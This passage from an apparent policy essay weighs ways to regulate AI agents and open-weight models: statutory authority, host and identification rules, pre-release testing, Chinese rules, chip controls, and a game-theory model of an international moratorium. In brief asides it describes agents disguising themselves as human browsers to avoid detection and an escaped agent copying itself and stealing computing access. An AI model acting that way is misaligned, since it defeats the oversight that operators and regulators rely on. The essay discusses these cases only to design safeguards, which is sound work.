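The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require companies to slow down. In a blog comment, one reader replied that no existing statute mentions limits on AI training or on how companies divide their computing power. The president would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law does not authorise tariffs, and Congress wrote the Defense Production Act mainly to increase production, not to restrict it. The reader estimated that a new statute and its regulations would take four to six years. Another commenter objected that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Although these are only blog comments, they identify a real weakness in plans that depend on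 quick action.

Inspectors also need a legal right of entry, like the one bank supervisors have in Karpf's comparison, because AI companies can withdraw voluntary access just when an inspection threatens their plans. Illinois's law partly solves this by entitling auditors to the materials they need, but yearly audits would be too infrequent to enforce a cap on research.

### Rules for hosts and for the places agents visit

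A law could require companies that host models to check who their customers are, keep records, and cut off agents that attack other systems. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report large training runs. Hosts abroad could ignore such requirements, but investigators could sometimes use a victim's records to trace an attack to a host's servers.

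Companies that use agents would also have to know what those agents connect to. During the June suspension, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to find every internal tool and automated workflow that could send a request to the banned models. They also had to consider the nationality of the employees behind those requests. Tracing these connections can be hard, because one employee might start an agent that calls a second agent, which uses a model the employee has never heard of.

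An identification rule would require agents to identify themselves to the systems they visit. In one possible design, the company that runs an agent adds a digital signature to each request. A website checks the signature against a public register and can then limit what the agent may do, or complain to the company responsible. The EU AI Act already requires systems that interact directly with people to disclose that they are AI, but this doesn't help a website that an agent uses on someone's behalf.

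A dishonest operator would leave out the signature and make the agent look like a person using a browser. Websites could look for unusual speed or repetition, but an agent can slow down to avoid detection. An access rule is more reliable because it limits what any unverified visitor can do. If the shop's payment company requires a person to approve refunds above a daily total of $500, a faulty script can't empty the account, whichever model wrote it.

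| Measure | Who could evade it | How regulators would notice | Effect on someone running an open model privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Foreign sellers; developers below the threshold; customers who change the scaffold | Test purchases, cloud records and capability tests | Little once the weights are public |
| Liability | Companies that can't pay; anonymous users | Lawsuits and incident reports | Some, if the victim can identify the user |
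| Research computing limits | Companies that disguise research or rent chips abroad | Bills, electricity use and embedded evaluators | None on existing models; slower progress later |
| Duties on hosts | Foreign hosts | Test purchases and victims' records | None |
| Identification and access rules | Agents that pose as people | Suspicious behaviour, though not reliably | Limits the harm to others |

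Access rules are the only measure in the table that works in much the same way whether an agent runs on Claude, Kimi or an unregistered model. They also place the burden on possible victims, including small businesses that may not know how to protect themselves.

### Open models before and after release

A government has the most control over an open-weight model before its developer publishes it. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. The FRONTIER Act gives releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. Neither requires the developer to get permission to release the weights.

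A stronger law could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. It could also require developers to offer the model only through hosts for the first few months. If a serious problem emerged then, the hosts could switch the model off. Defenders could also use those months to fix flaws the model found, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview.

In the United States, developers might challenge a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on free speech. According to Harvard Law Review, existing exemptions for published software and "informational materials" reflect the same constitutional values. A temporary delay for a model that failed a specific test would probably be easier to defend than a general ban.

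After a model is released, how much hosting rules can achieve depends on the model's size. Kimi K3.1 Pro is so big that most of its users need a host. If American hosts had to verify customers and filter dangerous requests, those rules would cover many of its users, even though Moonshot, its developer, never agreed to them. Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, so its users don't need a host. As smaller models become more capable, hosting rules will cover a shrinking share of dangerous use.

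It is unclear whether state laws bind companies that host other developers' models. New York's RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in the state, which could include a Chinese model on a New York server. But most of its duties fall on large developers, and a Chinese company might have too little revenue to qualify as one, or no American assets from which to collect a fine. One clause penalises "any person" who operates a large frontier model without the required filing. That clause might apply to a host, but only large developers have to file. The state's Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules under the Act, could settle whether hosts are covered.

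Ordinary law still applies to someone who runs an open-weight agent privately. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever software the intruder uses, and a victim can sue. The government has little reason to intervene when an honest programmer repairs the tax fault on a private machine. The law usually acts against a criminal only after the damage is done, so quick security updates and access rules matter more in that case. If an agent escaped its user's control and tried to copy itself, identity checks by hosting companies would make it harder for the agent to rent computers, but wouldn't stop it from stealing access to them.

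### Developers in China

China's AI rules don't reach the users whom American regulators worry about most. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must keep out forbidden content, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. They don't limit how long an agent may work unsupervised or protect an American shop from an attacker who has downloaded a Chinese model.

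The Chinese government could still order Moonshot or DeepSeek to stop publishing weights, but it may not want to, because free models help Chinese companies win users abroad.

The United States can try to slow Chinese developers by restricting their supply of chips. Export controls work better on chips than on software because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Amodei supports three bills on the subject, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The first would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, the second would let Congress review chip sales to China, and the third would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

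Buyers can evade chip controls by smuggling chips, renting them in another country or using Chinese ones. Location checks would help against smuggling, and the House bill on remote access is meant to deal with renting. Chip controls could slow the next generation of Chinese agents and make it harder for Chinese hosts to serve many customers, but they can't remove a model that is already on someone's computer.

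### Would rival states agree to stop?

Many critics of an international halt believe that each country would gain by cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), uses a game between two states to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. Each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. The result depends mainly on four quantities:

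- **C** is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely.
- **W** is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- **Δ** (delta) is the leading state's head start.
- **σ** (sigma) is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

A simplified example shows how C changes the decision. Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the one that pauses still wins 20 percent of the time, which is an invented number. When a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C.

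| Cost of losing control (C) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing gives 0.56, pausing 0.50 | Racing gives 0.28, pausing 0.08 | Both race |
| 3 | Racing gives 0.32, pausing 0.50 | Racing gives −0.03, pausing −0.16 | Each copies the other |
| 10 | Racing gives −0.52, pausing 0.50 | Racing gives −1.08, pausing −1.00 | Both pause |

When C is 1, each state races whatever the other does. When C is 3, a state prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too, so a treaty with inspections could lead both to pause. When C is 10, a state pauses even if its rival races, because joining the race would make a catastrophe more likely. In this example, the first change in behavior comes at a C of 1.5 and the second at 7.5.

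Roussel and colleagues also find a fourth possibility when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. This is a warning for the United States, whose companies lead. Chip controls could widen that lead and make a close race between the two countries less likely. But they could also increase hostility, which raises W and makes each side more afraid of losing.

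The model treats each country as a single decision-maker and assumes that a pause removes all the danger. The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues find that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. They argue that the chances of one are improving because governments act on the risk they perceive, and experts and the public have become more worried. Most of their evidence for this comes from Western countries, so it is weak evidence about the Chinese government.

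The AI Futures Project proposes a deal in which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040 and verify that both are slowing down. In Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, suggests that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Such openness would make it harder to race in secret, but neither government has much experience letting the other inspect its technology companies. The United States set up an agency for on-site arms inspections only in 1988, after decades of nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union.

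The United States and China have agreed on narrower limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A duty to warn each other about escaped agents could be a reasonable next step, since neither country would have to give up any capability and an escaped agent could harm either one.

The United States and China are much less likely to jointly ban the sale of today's agents. Roussel and colleagues can find a selfish reason for each country to prevent loss of control over superintelligence, because it would harm both. But a mistake such as a coding agent refunding an American shop's customers twice does not harm China.
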